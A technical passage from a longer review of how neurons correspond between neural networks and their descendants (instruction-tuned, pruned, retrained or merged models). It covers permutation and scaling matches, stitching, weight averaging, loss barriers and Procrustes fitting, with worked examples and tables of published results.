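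For the first 30 blocks, the p-values lie between 10⁻⁶¹⁴ and 10⁻³²³. Under the test's formula, these correspond to rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.48 if the test ranked 11,008 neurons, or 0.25 to 0.35 if it ranked all 22,016 in the wider MLP. So the gate and up-projection matchings probably agreed on between a quarter and a half of the neurons. In block 31, where the new MLP failed to learn the old one's function, the correlation was about 0.1 or less.

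These neurons cannot have inherited their order, because the new MLPs started from random weights. They came to resemble Llama 2's neurons by learning nearly the same function, which fits the identifiability theorems discussed earlier. Matching can therefore require a permutation when someone has retrained part of a descendant from scratch.

### A perfect match can hide a large change

Even if every neuron matched its own index, the neurons might have changed a great deal. Each up-projection row in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 weights. By the same calculation as for chance correlations in the previous section, the best of 11,008 random candidates would reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.06. A neuron whose weights had turned by 60 degrees would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its original weights, so it would easily match its own index.

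Real neurons resemble each other more than random vectors do, so the true margin is smaller, but it still seems to be wide. *Find the Lady* (2023) found that the matrix of similarities between the weights of neurons in a layer was essentially diagonal, so matching each neuron to the one with the highest cosine similarity could undo an unknown shuffle.

The Qwen experiment shows the same effect in residual channels. As training continued, the new embeddings had to fit the old layers. Zhang and Goldstein fitted the best rotation between the old and new embeddings, then looked for the permutation closest to it. From 4.8 billion tokens onwards, this permutation matched all 896 channels to their original positions. The rotation's diagonal entries would all be 1 if each new channel lined up exactly with its old one, but they averaged 0.28 when the permutation first matched every channel, and still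 only 0.36 after 12 billion tokens.

They also added random noise to the embeddings of two models. When the noise was as large as the weights themselves, the diagonal entries of the fitted rotation still averaged more than 0.99. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 50% to 27% in one model and from 54% to 26% in the other, which is close to guessing. Coordinates can therefore be matched correctly even when a model has lost almost all of its ability.

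### Instruction tuning

Measuring how far individual neurons move requires comparing each one directly with its counterpart. Most available measurements compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version and assume from the start that neurons with the same index are counterparts.

*Flash Interpretability* (2025) used the output layer of Llama 3.1 8B to find the token most strongly associated with each up-projection neuron. For 75.4% of these neurons, the neuron at the same index in the instruction-tuned version had the same top token. Chance agreement would be negligible with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens. The remaining neurons may have changed only slightly, because a small shift in the weights can swap two nearly tied tokens. A matching top token also does not prove that the rest of the neuron's weights stayed the same.

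*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether neurons that predict false answers already exist before instruction tuning. In six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, the researchers trained a sparse classifier to recognise false answers from how much each neuron contributed to its MLP's output. The classifier relied on fewer than one neuron in 1,000. The researchers then applied the classifier to the base models with the same neuron indices and weights, and it predicted false answers better than chance in all six.

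This is a functional test of index identity, but it can't show that the individual neurons carried over without also measuring how well randomly chosen neurons transfer to the base model. Within the instruction-tuned models, classifiers built from randomly chosen neurons also did better than chance in most cases. On one set of questions for Mistral-7B, they reached 62%, compared with 78% for the selected neurons.

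Gao and colleagues also measured how much each neuron's up-projection and down-projection weights changed, and ranked all the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). The selected neurons had changed less than most, with an average rank of about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. These ranks are relative, so even the least changed neuron in a heavily retrained model may have changed a lot.

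They did not reuse the classifier's original decision threshold on the base models, because activation magnitudes often shift significantly during fine-tuning. This suggests positive scale factors may be useful even where no neuron has changed position, though they do not report the factors for individual neurons.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found much less stability. For each of three tasks (refusing requests, naming capitals, and subject-verb agreement), it compared the 200 most important neurons in a base model with the 200 most important in its instruction-tuned version. Depending on the task, the two sets shared 17 to 58 neurons (8.5% to 29%). The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces the individual neurons but leaves the task in the same layers.

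That conclusion is too strong. A neuron that drops from 190th to 210th in importance counts as replaced, even if its weights have hardly changed. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 200 would share 0.3 neurons on average, or a little over one if most of them were in the last three layers, as they were here. The observed overlaps of 17 to 39 are far higher. It would also help to know how much the top 200 change when the same model gets a new sample of prompts. The result is evidence that neurons change in importance, which could happen even if every neuron kept its position in the network.

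The amount of change also varies greatly between neurons. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) compared Llama 3 with a version of LLaVA-NeXT trained from it to handle images. For each neuron index, it summed the absolute changes in all the weights at that index. A few neurons had changed far more than the rest. An average over the layer would hide these neurons, which may be the most interesting in the comparison.

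### The choice of text matters

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared whole layers of Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning. Layers at the same depth had similar activations on web text, but the later layers were much less similar on prompts designed to test instruction following.

*Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) found that fine-tuning significantly altered which neurons responded to a given type of instruction. In LLaMA-2-7B, the neurons that began responding after fine-tuning were mainly in early and late layers. In mixture-of-experts models, the experts responded to instructions in much the same way before and after fine-tuning, so comparing only the experts may miss changes in the neurons inside them.

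A matching should therefore come with separate correlations for general text and for text from the fine-tuning domain. If a neuron correlates at 0.98 on web text and 0.6 on instructions, averaging the two gives 0.79, which is inaccurate for both kinds of text.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to change far fewer weights than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers ten models and seven training algorithms, including DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only 5% to 30% of the weights changed. Training just those weights produced a model nearly identical to the fully trained one.

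*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same range, with 70% to 95% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with only about 5% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. A weight counts as unchanged if it stays within a tolerance, so very small updates are not counted. The figures also don't measure the size of the changes, so a supervised update that changes nearly every weight could still be tiny.

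Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were spread across nearly all the weight matrices. If 5% of the weights change and the changes are spread evenly, a neuron with 4,096 up-projection weights has about 205 changed ones. Almost every neuron would then change slightly, so the share that stay exactly the same would be close to zero, not 70% to 95%.

Matching each neuron to the one with the same index should therefore be an especially strong baseline after reinforcement learning. This is an inference from the weights, but the activations still need checking because a small change in many early neurons can alter the inputs to every later layer.

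### Continued pretraining

Further pretraining on a large new corpus can change neurons more than a short round of fine-tuning. Llemma and the retokenised Qwen model show that the original order can survive it, but neither result gives the distribution of changes in individual MLP neurons. The Llemma result is only a p-value, the smallest that could be reported. The Qwen result is a fitted rotation of the residual channels, from an unusual experiment that replaced the whole embedding matrix.

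The most useful missing measurement is the activation correlation between neurons at the same index in Llama 2, CodeLlama and Llemma, computed on the same general and mathematical text. It is simple to compute and would show whether 750 billion tokens of further training left the typical correlation at 0.95 or at 0.3, since the published p-values are compatible with either.

Since a feature can also move to a combination of neurons, some studies measure drift in the latents of sparse autoencoders instead.

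### Pruned descendants

Neurons usually no longer match by index after a developer prunes a model, because deleting neurons renumbers those that remain. Meta used pruning to make Llama 3.2-3B, which has 28 blocks with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, from Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks with 14,336.

Zhu and colleagues compared every block of one model with every block of the other, using the test that matches gate and up-projection outputs separately. They counted two blocks as related if the p-value was below 10⁻⁴. With 896 pairs of blocks, about 0.09 false matches would be expected by chance. Every block of the smaller model had exactly one counterpart, in the original order. Only blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no counterpart, which suggests that Meta removed every sixth block, starting with block 11.

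They also plotted the matching between neurons in the first block of each model. The 8,192 surviving neurons came from all parts of the original 14,336, so comparing neurons by index would pair mostly unrelated ones, and a rectangular assignment is needed instead. If the pruning kept the remaining neurons in order, their partners' indices should increase steadily, with neuron i of the small model matched to one near neuron 1.75i of the large model. A few exceptions to this order would point to mistakes in the matching.

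Weights are hard to compare here because the residual stream also shrank, from 4,096 channels to 3,072, so the weight rows have different lengths. Activations can be compared instead, since both models can process the same tokens. Scale factors also matter because each neuron has lost a quarter of its input channels and further training has adjusted the rest.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison on four other pruned models, and in two of them some blocks had no detected counterpart:

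| Descendant | Parent | Blocks with a detected counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | 28 of 28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | 13 of 16 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama 2-7B | 32 of 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama 2-7B | 23 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth-Base | Llama 3.1-8B | 16 of 16 |

The Minitron model consists of blocks 1 to 15 and 32 of its parent, so its block 16 corresponds to the parent's block 32 rather than block 16. Its developers removed whole blocks, so within each surviving block the natural first guess is again that each neuron kept its index.

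Developers can also enlarge a model by copying blocks. Zhang and Goldstein confirmed that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 blocks of Mistral-7B followed by the last 24. Mistral has 32 blocks, so the middle 16 appear twice, and each of their neurons has two counterparts in the larger model. A one-to-one matching across the whole network would leave one of these counterparts unmatched.

A model can also inherit only part of a block. StripedHyena-Nous-7B took some of its weights from Mistral-7B. In the first block, Zhu and colleagues found very strong evidence that the two models share query and value weights. The gate and up-projection gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, but the down-projection gave 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰. The neurons' output weights therefore seem to come from Mistral, but the tests found no evidence that their input weights do.

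### Early and late checkpoints of one run

Two checkpoints from a single training run also share a neuron order, so the baseline is again to match each neuron to the one with the same index. But an early neuron may not yet represent anything its later version does. Weight matching will probably find the correct partner long before the two neurons' activations become similar. If activation matching gives a different partner, one should first check whether the early neuron had a stable function.

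Runs that share their early training and then separate are a harder case. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to otherwise identical training runs. Changes made early in training reliably caused the runs to diverge, but this effect weakened rapidly for changes made later. They measured the distance and the loss barrier between the resulting networks before and after aligning them with a permutation.

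Two runs can diverge without reordering their neurons, so it is useful to compare the results before and after alignment. The runs might learn different features while each neuron keeps some trace of its original weights, as the channels did in Zhang and Goldstein's models with a shared seed. In that case, a permutation should help little. If the permutation greatly improves the activation correlations on held-out text, the two runs have probably put similar features in different neurons.

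Comparing several checkpoints from one run, not just the first and last, would show whether a neuron's correlation with its final version rises gradually or changes abruptly. Plotting this correlation, measured at the neuron's own index, alongside its highest correlation with any other neuron would show whether another neuron had taken over its role.

### What to report for a pair

No published study seems to have compared index identity, permutation, positive scaling and a general linear map on the same base model and descendant. Zhang and Goldstein come closest, since they fit a rotation and then a permutation, but they do this to establish descent, not to measure how much each map explains. Zhu and colleagues fitted a least-squares map to undo a rotation and found that it also aligned independent models. A comparison of maps therefore needs held-out data and an unrelated pair of models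 as a control.

For the permutation and scaling part of that comparison, five measurements are enough to separate the main possibilities:

- **Share matched to own index.** This is the fraction of neurons that the solver pairs with the neuron at the same position. Chance gives 1/h. It should be computed from weights and from activations separately.
- **Correlation at own index.** The full distribution is more useful than the mean, because a few neurons may have changed far more than the rest.
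- **Spread of the scale factors.** The median and the 5th and 95th percentiles show whether the whole layer changed scale or only some neurons did. The product of the input and output factors then shows whether the change cancels.
- **Unexplained variance.** For a map M, this is ‖RM − R′‖²/‖R′‖² on held-out text. Like the formula for the scale factors, it does not subtract the means.
- **Neurons without a partner.** These are neurons whose best held-out correlation is no higher than the same procedure finds on mismatched text.

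The unexplained variance is most informative when computed for four maps: index identity, scaling at the same index, permutation alone, and permutation with scaling. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, no two of which fire on the same token, and each parent neuron's activation vector has length 1. In the descendant, 90 neurons are unchanged, four have swapped places in pairs, four respond twice as strongly, and two have entirely new responses, also of length 1. The total squared length of the descendant's activations is 90 + 4 + 16 + 2 = 112.

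| Map | Squared error | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Index identity | 16 | 14.3% |
| Scaling at the same index | 6 | 5.4% |
| Permutation | 8 | 7.1% |
| Permutation with scaling | 2 | 1.8% |

Adding a permutation to scaling reduces the error from 6 to 2, and the entire reduction comes from the four neurons that swapped places. Adding scaling to a permutation reduces the error from 8 to 2. Four of those six units come from the four neurons that doubled in strength, which have fitted scale factors of 2. The other two units come from the two neurons with new responses, which have fitted scale factors of 0 because their old responses don't help predict the new ones. The remaining error of 2 is the new activity, which neither reordering nor rescaling can explain.

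In a real layer these changes overlap, and one has to look at individual neurons:

| Pattern on held-out text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High correlation at own index, scale near 1 | the neuron's response has hardly changed |
| High correlation at own index, scale far from 1, output weights changed by the inverse factor | harmless rescaling |
| High correlation at own index, scale far from 1, output weights unchanged | the neuron now has a stronger or weaker effect |
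| Low correlation at own index, high correlation with another neuron, and the weights agree | reordering |
| Low correlation at own index, but nearly the same weights | earlier layers have changed the neuron's inputs |
| Moderate correlation at own index and no better partner | the neuron has changed but kept part of its old response |
| No partner above the chance level | the response is new, has disappeared, or is now spread over several neurons |

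## Testing sufficiency by joining layers and averaging weights

The unexplained variance from the previous section measures how much of a layer's activity a map fails to reproduce, but not whether the rest of the network depends on the missing part. Researchers test this in two ways. Stitching sends one network's activations through a map into the later layers of another. Weight averaging reorders one network's neurons to match the other's, averages the two sets of weights and checks whether the resulting network still works. Most published results come from independently trained image classifiers, which are much harder to align than a parent and its descendant.

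### How stitching works

Unlike the earlier exchange of single neurons, stitching replaces a whole layer, and the second model's early layers don't run at all. Godfrey and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take two trained networks, A and B, of the same design and freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer. Keep A up to that layer and B after it.
3. Insert a map between the two halves.
4. Train only the map, on the ordinary training images and labels.
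5. Measure the joined network's accuracy on validation images.

The stitching penalty is

(accuracy of A + accuracy of B)/2 − accuracy of the stitched network.

If A scores 92%, B scores 90% and the stitched network scores 85%, the penalty is 6 points. When B is a reordered and positively rescaled copy of A, some map PD makes the penalty zero.

The mean score of the two networks is a sensible baseline when they are equally skilled, but it can mislead when one is descended from the other. Suppose the parent scores 50% on the fine-tuning task, the descendant scores 90%, and the parent's early layers stitched to the descendant's late layers score 75%. The penalty relative to the mean is −5 points, even though the stitched model scores 15 points below the descendant. A better test for related checkpoints compares the stitched model with the one that supplied its late layers, and is run in both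 directions.

### Stitching 32 pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers

Godfrey and colleagues trained 100 copies of a five-layer CNN from different random seeds and drew 32 pairs from them. The networks averaged 91.3% accuracy. As in the retraining test, the maps acted on channels. To train a permutation by gradient descent, they let each channel match partially with several channels in the other network, then used the Hungarian algorithm to round the result to a true permutation.

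They compared three main kinds of stitch. The table gives the number of free parameters for 512 channels, the width of the last layers in these networks.

| Stitch | Free parameters | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation with positive scaling | 512, and a choice of ordering | under 10 points at all but one layer |
| Rank-1 linear map | 1,023 | significantly higher |
| General linear map | 262,144 | close to zero |

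The rank-1 comparison shows that the number of parameters doesn't explain why the restricted map works. Even after a correction for the number of possible orderings, the rank-1 maps form the larger family. They are a weak baseline, though, because they reduce all of A's channels to a single number at each position in the image. B's late layers therefore receive only multiples of one fixed pattern, and a ten-class classifier would be unlikely to work well with that input.

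For the other stitches, the penalty rose up to the third activation layer and fell again at the last one.

Permutation with positive scaling is not sufficient for these networks by the definition used here, because a general linear map does clearly better on held-out images. But permutation with positive scaling still accounts for a lot of the difference between the networks. With a penalty of 10 points, accuracy is still about 81%, on a task where guessing gives 10%. The best map of the form PD may do better than the one Godfrey and colleagues found, since their search is approximate.

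After rounding the permutation, they ran the training images through the stitched network once more to update the batch normalisation means and variances in B's later layers, a step they call critical. Some of the recovery therefore comes from rescaling neurons after the stitch, which is not part of the map PD, so the restricted map looks better than it would alone.

Flexible stitches can also hide differences between networks. The gap between the two maps shows that many of the networks' neurons do not correspond one to one, and that the general linear map made up for this by mixing them. Someone who had tried only general linear maps would have seen almost no penalty and might have concluded that the two networks represent images in the same way.

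Even the restricted stitch is trained on the labels, so it only has to preserve what B's late layers use to classify. A feature that A has and B lacks doesn't lower the stitched network's accuracy if the task doesn't need it.

### Residual networks and transformers

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on 16 pairs each of ResNet20 and ResNet18 networks, again on CIFAR-10. The penalties for ResNet20, a narrow network with 16 to 64 channels per layer, were significantly higher than for the simple CNN, especially in later layers. The wider ResNet18 generally had lower penalties, except at one layer near the end, where accuracy fell to chance. The researchers could not satisfactorily explain that failure.

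Stitching generally worked less well inside residual blocks than between them, even with a general linear stitch. In ResNet20, the permutation with scaling usually beat the rank-1 map between blocks, but inside blocks it did worse than every other stitch. This is probably because a stitch inside a block translates only the block's own branch, while the skip connection carries A's residual stream into B untranslated.

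This matters for transformers because their MLP neurons also sit inside residual blocks. To test those neurons alone, one can run both models in full and replace only the hidden activations of one MLP in B with the mapped activations from A, which leaves B's residual stream in place.

Godfrey and colleagues also stitched small vision transformers after each block, and using a map PD there gave large penalties. They expected this because no activation function follows the last linear layer of a block. The symmetry of the residual stream at these points is a rotation, so the large penalties are not evidence against matching MLP neurons.

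### Averaging weights

The second test needs no trained map. One takes the straight line between two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, and looks for a rise in the loss L along it. The loss barrier is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)].

The barrier is usually highest at the midpoint, which is the average of the two networks' weights. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

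The two-neuron network from the first section shows why neuron order matters when averaging weights. Averaging it with a copy whose neurons are swapped gives two identical neurons, ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5), each with an output weight of 5.5. For the input (1, 2), the averaged network outputs 27.5, whereas the network and its copy both output 35. Undoing the swap before averaging removes the error.

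The neurons' scales also have to match before averaging. Suppose the copy has its neurons in the right order, but someone has multiplied the input weights and bias of neuron 1 by 4 and divided its output weight by 4. In the averaged network, the neuron's value for (1, 2) is 10 instead of 4 and its output weight is 5 instead of 8, so it contributes 50 instead of 32, which a permutation can't fix.

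Entezari and colleagues (2021) conjectured that permutation accounts for the barriers between trained networks. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) formally states that for wide enough networks trained on the same task by stochastic gradient descent, there should almost always be a permutation of the hidden neurons that brings the barrier close to zero.

### Where permutation removes the barrier

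The best-known evidence for the conjecture comes from *Git Re-Basin*, in which Ainsworth and colleagues introduced their three matching methods. On MNIST, all three removed the barrier between independently trained MLPs. On CIFAR-10, weight matching did the same for very wide ResNet20 networks. On ImageNet, it cut the barrier by only 67%.

On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained at the standard network width but shrank to zero as the networks grew wider. Zhou, Yang and colleagues report in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* that the networks with no barrier were 32 times the standard width.

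Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that their method may fail on narrow networks because the search misses a good permutation, or because the networks differ by something other than a permutation, perhaps a general linear map. The failures don't show which explanation is right. A ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 permutations that leave its function unchanged, so a failed search is very weak evidence that no good one exists. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed networks for which no permutation removes the barrier, using weights that ordinary training would not produce. The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee low barriers, which also depend on which solutions training finds.

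They could not find low barriers early in training either. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, showed that here, at least, the search was to blame. They trained pairs of VGG-16 image classifiers and matched them at many points during training. Weight matching failed before about epoch 80. But a permutation computed at the end of training also worked on the earlier checkpoints, where it left an error barrier of 3 to 8 percentage points at any time in training. Without permutation, the barrier between the fully trained networks was about 70 points. (A low barrier at the very start means little, because two networks that are guessing have no accuracy to lose.)

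This fits the earlier evidence that neurons keep their positions during a run. If one run's neurons had changed positions halfway through training, the same permutation would not have aligned the two runs both before and after the change.

The same study found several other limits of weight matching:

- It depends on the largest weights. Deleting the smallest weights made no difference to the matching, but deleting weights at random made it worse.
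- It finds the right permutation for layers near the input earlier in training than for later layers.
- It does poorly on heavily pruned networks. Matching the original, unpruned networks and applying that permutation to the pruned ones gave lower barriers.

Activation matching was generally more reliable, though not always better. A practical way to match checkpoints from early in training is to match late checkpoints and reuse the result.

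A low barrier between each pair of networks does not imply that the whole group shares one ordering of neurons. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues trained three networks, aligned two of them to the third, and measured the barrier between those two. This barrier fell as the networks grew wider, but stayed much higher than when the two were aligned directly. The result is a reason to be cautious about comparing several independent runs through one anchor.

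### A low barrier without matching neurons

It is tempting to conclude that two networks with no barrier must have nearly the same weights once their neurons are in order. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured the distance between independently trained networks before and after weight matching and found that it hardly changed:

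| Dataset and network | Reduction in distance | Remaining loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 6.6% | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 7.0% | 0.167 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 17.9% | −0.183 |
| MNIST, MLP | 20.3% | −0.033 |

A negative value means that the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals.

These reductions correspond to weak similarity. If the two sets of weights have equal length and were at right angles before matching, a 7% reduction in distance gives them a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Under the same assumptions, the similarity for the MNIST networks would be about 0.36.

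Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers through the singular vectors of each weight matrix, the directions along which the matrix stretches its input. The singular values were almost the same in every run. Weight matching mainly aligned the few directions with the largest singular values, which most influence a layer's output. The many weaker directions could stay unaligned without harming the averaged network. This is a serious gap for someone comparing features, because a rare feature may well depend on a weak direction.

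Activation matching worked in the same way. The permutations that Ainsworth and colleagues learn directly through the loss also give low barriers, but they did not line up these directions. So two permutations can both pass the test while pairing neurons by quite different criteria.

Zhou and colleagues looked at activations instead of weights. In pairs of networks with no barrier, each layer of the averaged network produced activations that pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of the two original networks' activations, even though those two sets of activations clearly differed from each other. The averaged network thus behaves rather like an ensemble, which averages the outputs of two models and can be accurate even if they work differently. Zhou and colleagues also prove that if each original network misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the inputs, and the averaging property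 holds exactly, the averaged network misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε.

### Variance collapse and its repair

Averaging two neurons that agree only partly also weakens their signal, and Jordan and colleagues found that this causes much of the barrier in deep networks. If two matched neurons in the first layer have equal variance and a correlation of ρ before the nonlinearity, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times the original variance. Matched neurons in Jordan and colleagues' networks typically had a correlation of about 0.4, which would reduce the variance by about 30%.

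The loss of variance seems to build up with depth, although the calculation is exact only for the first layer. By the last layers of a VGG network and a ResNet-50, the variance had fallen by a factor of more than ten. In an MLP with 35 layers, it was almost zero by the end of the network. The last layers then give nearly the same output for every image, so the network can't distinguish between the images.

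The remedy, REPAIR, gives every channel of the averaged network a new scale and shift, so that the channel's mean and standard deviation each equal the average of their values in the two original networks. With a correlation of 0.4, the scale factor in the first layer is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2.

For two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the barrier after permutation alone was 76 percentage points of accuracy, nearly all the accuracy such a network has. REPAIR reduced it to 20 points. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, REPAIR reduced the barrier by 90%, to 1.5 points.

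Scaling is essential here because no permutation can restore lost variance, but this is not evidence that a map PD is sufficient. REPAIR's factors change the averaged network and do not convert one network's activations into the other's. If the two networks were reordered and rescaled copies, putting their neurons in the same order and scale would make them identical, and averaging would lose no variance. The need for repair indicates that the matches are poor. At a correlation of 0.4, the best linear prediction of a neuron from its partner explains only 16% of its variance.

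Variance collapse also makes barriers harder to interpret. A high barrier may come from many small mismatches that add up over the layers, and a simple rescaling may remove most of it. The type of normalisation therefore matters too. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the usual batch normalisation in their ResNets with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity separately for each input and so probably offsets part of the collapse.

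### Merging models with different ancestors

Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) directly compared shared and separate ancestry in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*. They fine-tuned image classifiers on up to twelve tasks, such as classifying satellite images and pet breeds, and merged them into one model. In one condition, all the classifiers descended from the same pretrained VGG16 network. In the other, half descended from each of two networks trained independently on ImageNet-1k, a set of 1.2 million images. The researchers used weight matching between the two ancestors to find the permutation, then applied the same permutation to the descendants.

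The table shows the accuracy of plain weight averaging, as a percentage of what each fine-tuned model achieved on its own task.

| Models merged | 4 tasks | 8 tasks | 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, two ancestors, with permutation | 43.4 | 35.3 | 29.8 |
| The same, rescaled for each task | 76.8 | 66.7 | 55.3 |
| VGG16, one ancestor | 70.9 | 59.0 | 54.4 |
| The same, rescaled for each task | 88.9 | 81.9 | 73.4 |

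With permutation alone, the models with separate ancestors did far worse than those with a common ancestor. Rescaling helped a great deal in both conditions, but a gap remained. The search may not have found the best permutation, so the gap is an upper limit on what permutation fails to explain.

The rescaling resembles REPAIR, except that it sets each channel's mean and variance separately for every task, to match the model fine-tuned on that task. It therefore requires knowing which task an image belongs to. Using a single set of factors for all tasks helped with four tasks, but performance collapsed with twelve. No single diagonal matrix D could make all these task-specific corrections.

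### When related checkpoints can be averaged

Two copies of a partly trained network can often be trained separately and then averaged without permutation. In the VGG-16 experiments of Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, copies that separated after about five epochs and then saw the data in different orders had no barrier between them at the end of training. They cite earlier work in which copies could separate after about 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, without ending up with a barrier. Copies that separate earlier do end up with one, consistent with the results of Kwok and colleagues.

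Fine-tuned models usually separate long after that point. Averaging many models fine-tuned from one ancestor set an accuracy record on ImageNet in 2022. But models with a common ancestor can still have barriers between them. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found barriers between some fine-tuned models, and Zhou and colleagues cite another study that found them between models that rely on different mechanisms to reach their answers.

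The quality of the ancestor also seems to matter. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite averaged vision transformers fine-tuned on twelve tasks. The merged model kept 88.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy when the ancestor had been trained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images), but 31.6% when the ancestor had been trained only on the much smaller ImageNet-1k.

Part of this loss comes from averaging itself rather than from neurons. In an average of twelve models, each model's changes count for only a twelfth, and changes made for one task can interfere with another. However, with the weaker ancestor, the researchers also found a barrier on the straight line from the ancestor to a single fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning had moved that model out of its ancestor's low-loss region.

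Such a barrier can appear even when the neurons haven't changed places, so one has to compare the results before and after matching, as with the diverging runs in the previous section. If matching doesn't lower the barrier, reordering is probably not the cause.

### A change that neither test detects

A model can change even when both tests give a perfect result. In the review classifier described earlier, for example, fine-tuning on hotel reviews changed the output weight of the neuron for "cheap" from 2 to −2.

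Stitching the parent's early layers to the descendant's late layers requires no map, because the neuron responds identically in both models. The stitched model is the same as the descendant. The stitched model correctly classifies all negative hotel reviews that contain "cheap", while the parent misclassifies them all, so the penalty is −50 points.

Averaging the weights gives an output weight of 0 and a probability of 50%. On the same reviews, the parent has a loss of 2.13 and the descendant 0.13, for a mean of 1.13. The averaged model's loss is 0.69, so there is no barrier. The usual classification loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so two models that differ only in those weights can never have a barrier between them.

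## Testing sufficiency against rotations and general linear maps

A stitched network can classify well even if the map between its halves loses much of a layer's activity, because the later layers may not use the lost part. A more direct test fits a permutation with scaling, a rotation and a general linear map to the same two sets of activations, then compares how well each one matches the activations on new text. If the rotation and the general linear map do almost no better, permutation and scaling are sufficient for that layer.

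### Fitting every map to the same activations

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same documents, and divide the documents into three parts for fitting, validation and testing.
2. On the fitting part, find the best permutation with scaling, using the methods described earlier.
3. On the same part, find the best rotation and the best general linear map.
4. Use the validation part to choose any settings, such as the penalty on large weights in the linear map.
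5. On the test part, compute the unexplained variance of each map and of index identity, for the whole layer and for each neuron.

The linear map needs by far the most data because, in a Llama 2 MLP, it predicts each of the descendant's neurons from all h = 11,008 neurons of the parent. Let σ² be the variance of the part of a neuron's activity that no linear map can predict. With N independent tokens and normally distributed activations, ordinary least squares leaves an error of about (1 − h/N)σ² on the tokens used for fitting and about σ²N/(N − h) on new ones. For 20,000 tokens, these errors are 0.45σ² and 2.2σ². Scoring on the fitting tokens would therefore greatly overstate the linear map's accuracy, while scoring on new tokens could rank it below a permutation even if the best linear map is better. With a million tokens, both errors are within about 1% of σ². Real text needs more tokens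 because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

For a parent and its descendant, it helps to fit the general map M as a correction to the restricted map PD, using M = PD + E and penalising the size of E. Ordinary ridge regression instead penalises the size of M, which pulls the map towards zero, a poor guess for a fine-tuned model. A heavy penalty on E brings M back to PD. If one chooses the penalty on validation text, M should rarely do much worse than PD on the test text, and a clear gain over PD means that mixing neurons helps.

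### Orthogonal Procrustes

Finding the best rotation or reflection is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It asks for the matrix Q, with QᵀQ = I, that minimises

‖RQ − R′‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖R′‖² − 2 tr(QᵀRᵀR′).

Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q maximises the trace. The singular value decomposition of RᵀR′ is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with nonnegative entries s₁, …, s_h. The trace equals the sum of sᵢzᵢᵢ over i, where Z = VᵀQᵀU is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is at most s₁ + … + s_h. It reaches this value when Z = I, which gives Q = UVᵀ.

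The best rotation can be computed exactly, without a search. If Q has to be a permutation, maximising the same trace is an assignment problem. Khosla and Williams define a distance between networks for each case. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, so on the data used for fitting, the distance after the best rotation is never larger than after the best permutation.

### Putting the maps on the same scale

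That guarantee does not cover a permutation with scaling, because a rotation cannot increase one neuron's scale without changing the others. Before comparing two networks, Khosla and Williams subtract each neuron's mean and divide the whole activation matrix by a single number so that its squared entries sum to 1. The division removes a difference in overall scale, but not separate changes to individual neurons' scales.

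In the earlier example of a layer with 100 neurons, four neurons in the descendant had swapped places in pairs, four responded twice as strongly, two had entirely new responses, and the other 90 were unchanged. Suppose now that the layer belongs to a gated MLP, whose activations can be negative, and that two of those 90 neurons have instead mixed. Their activation vectors were a and b in the parent and are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 in the descendant.

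| Map | Squared error | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 9.2 | 8.2% |
| Permutation with scaling | 3 | 2.7% |
| Rotation | 8 | 7.1% |
| Rotation, then a scale for each neuron | 2 | 1.8% |
| General linear map | 2 | 1.8% |

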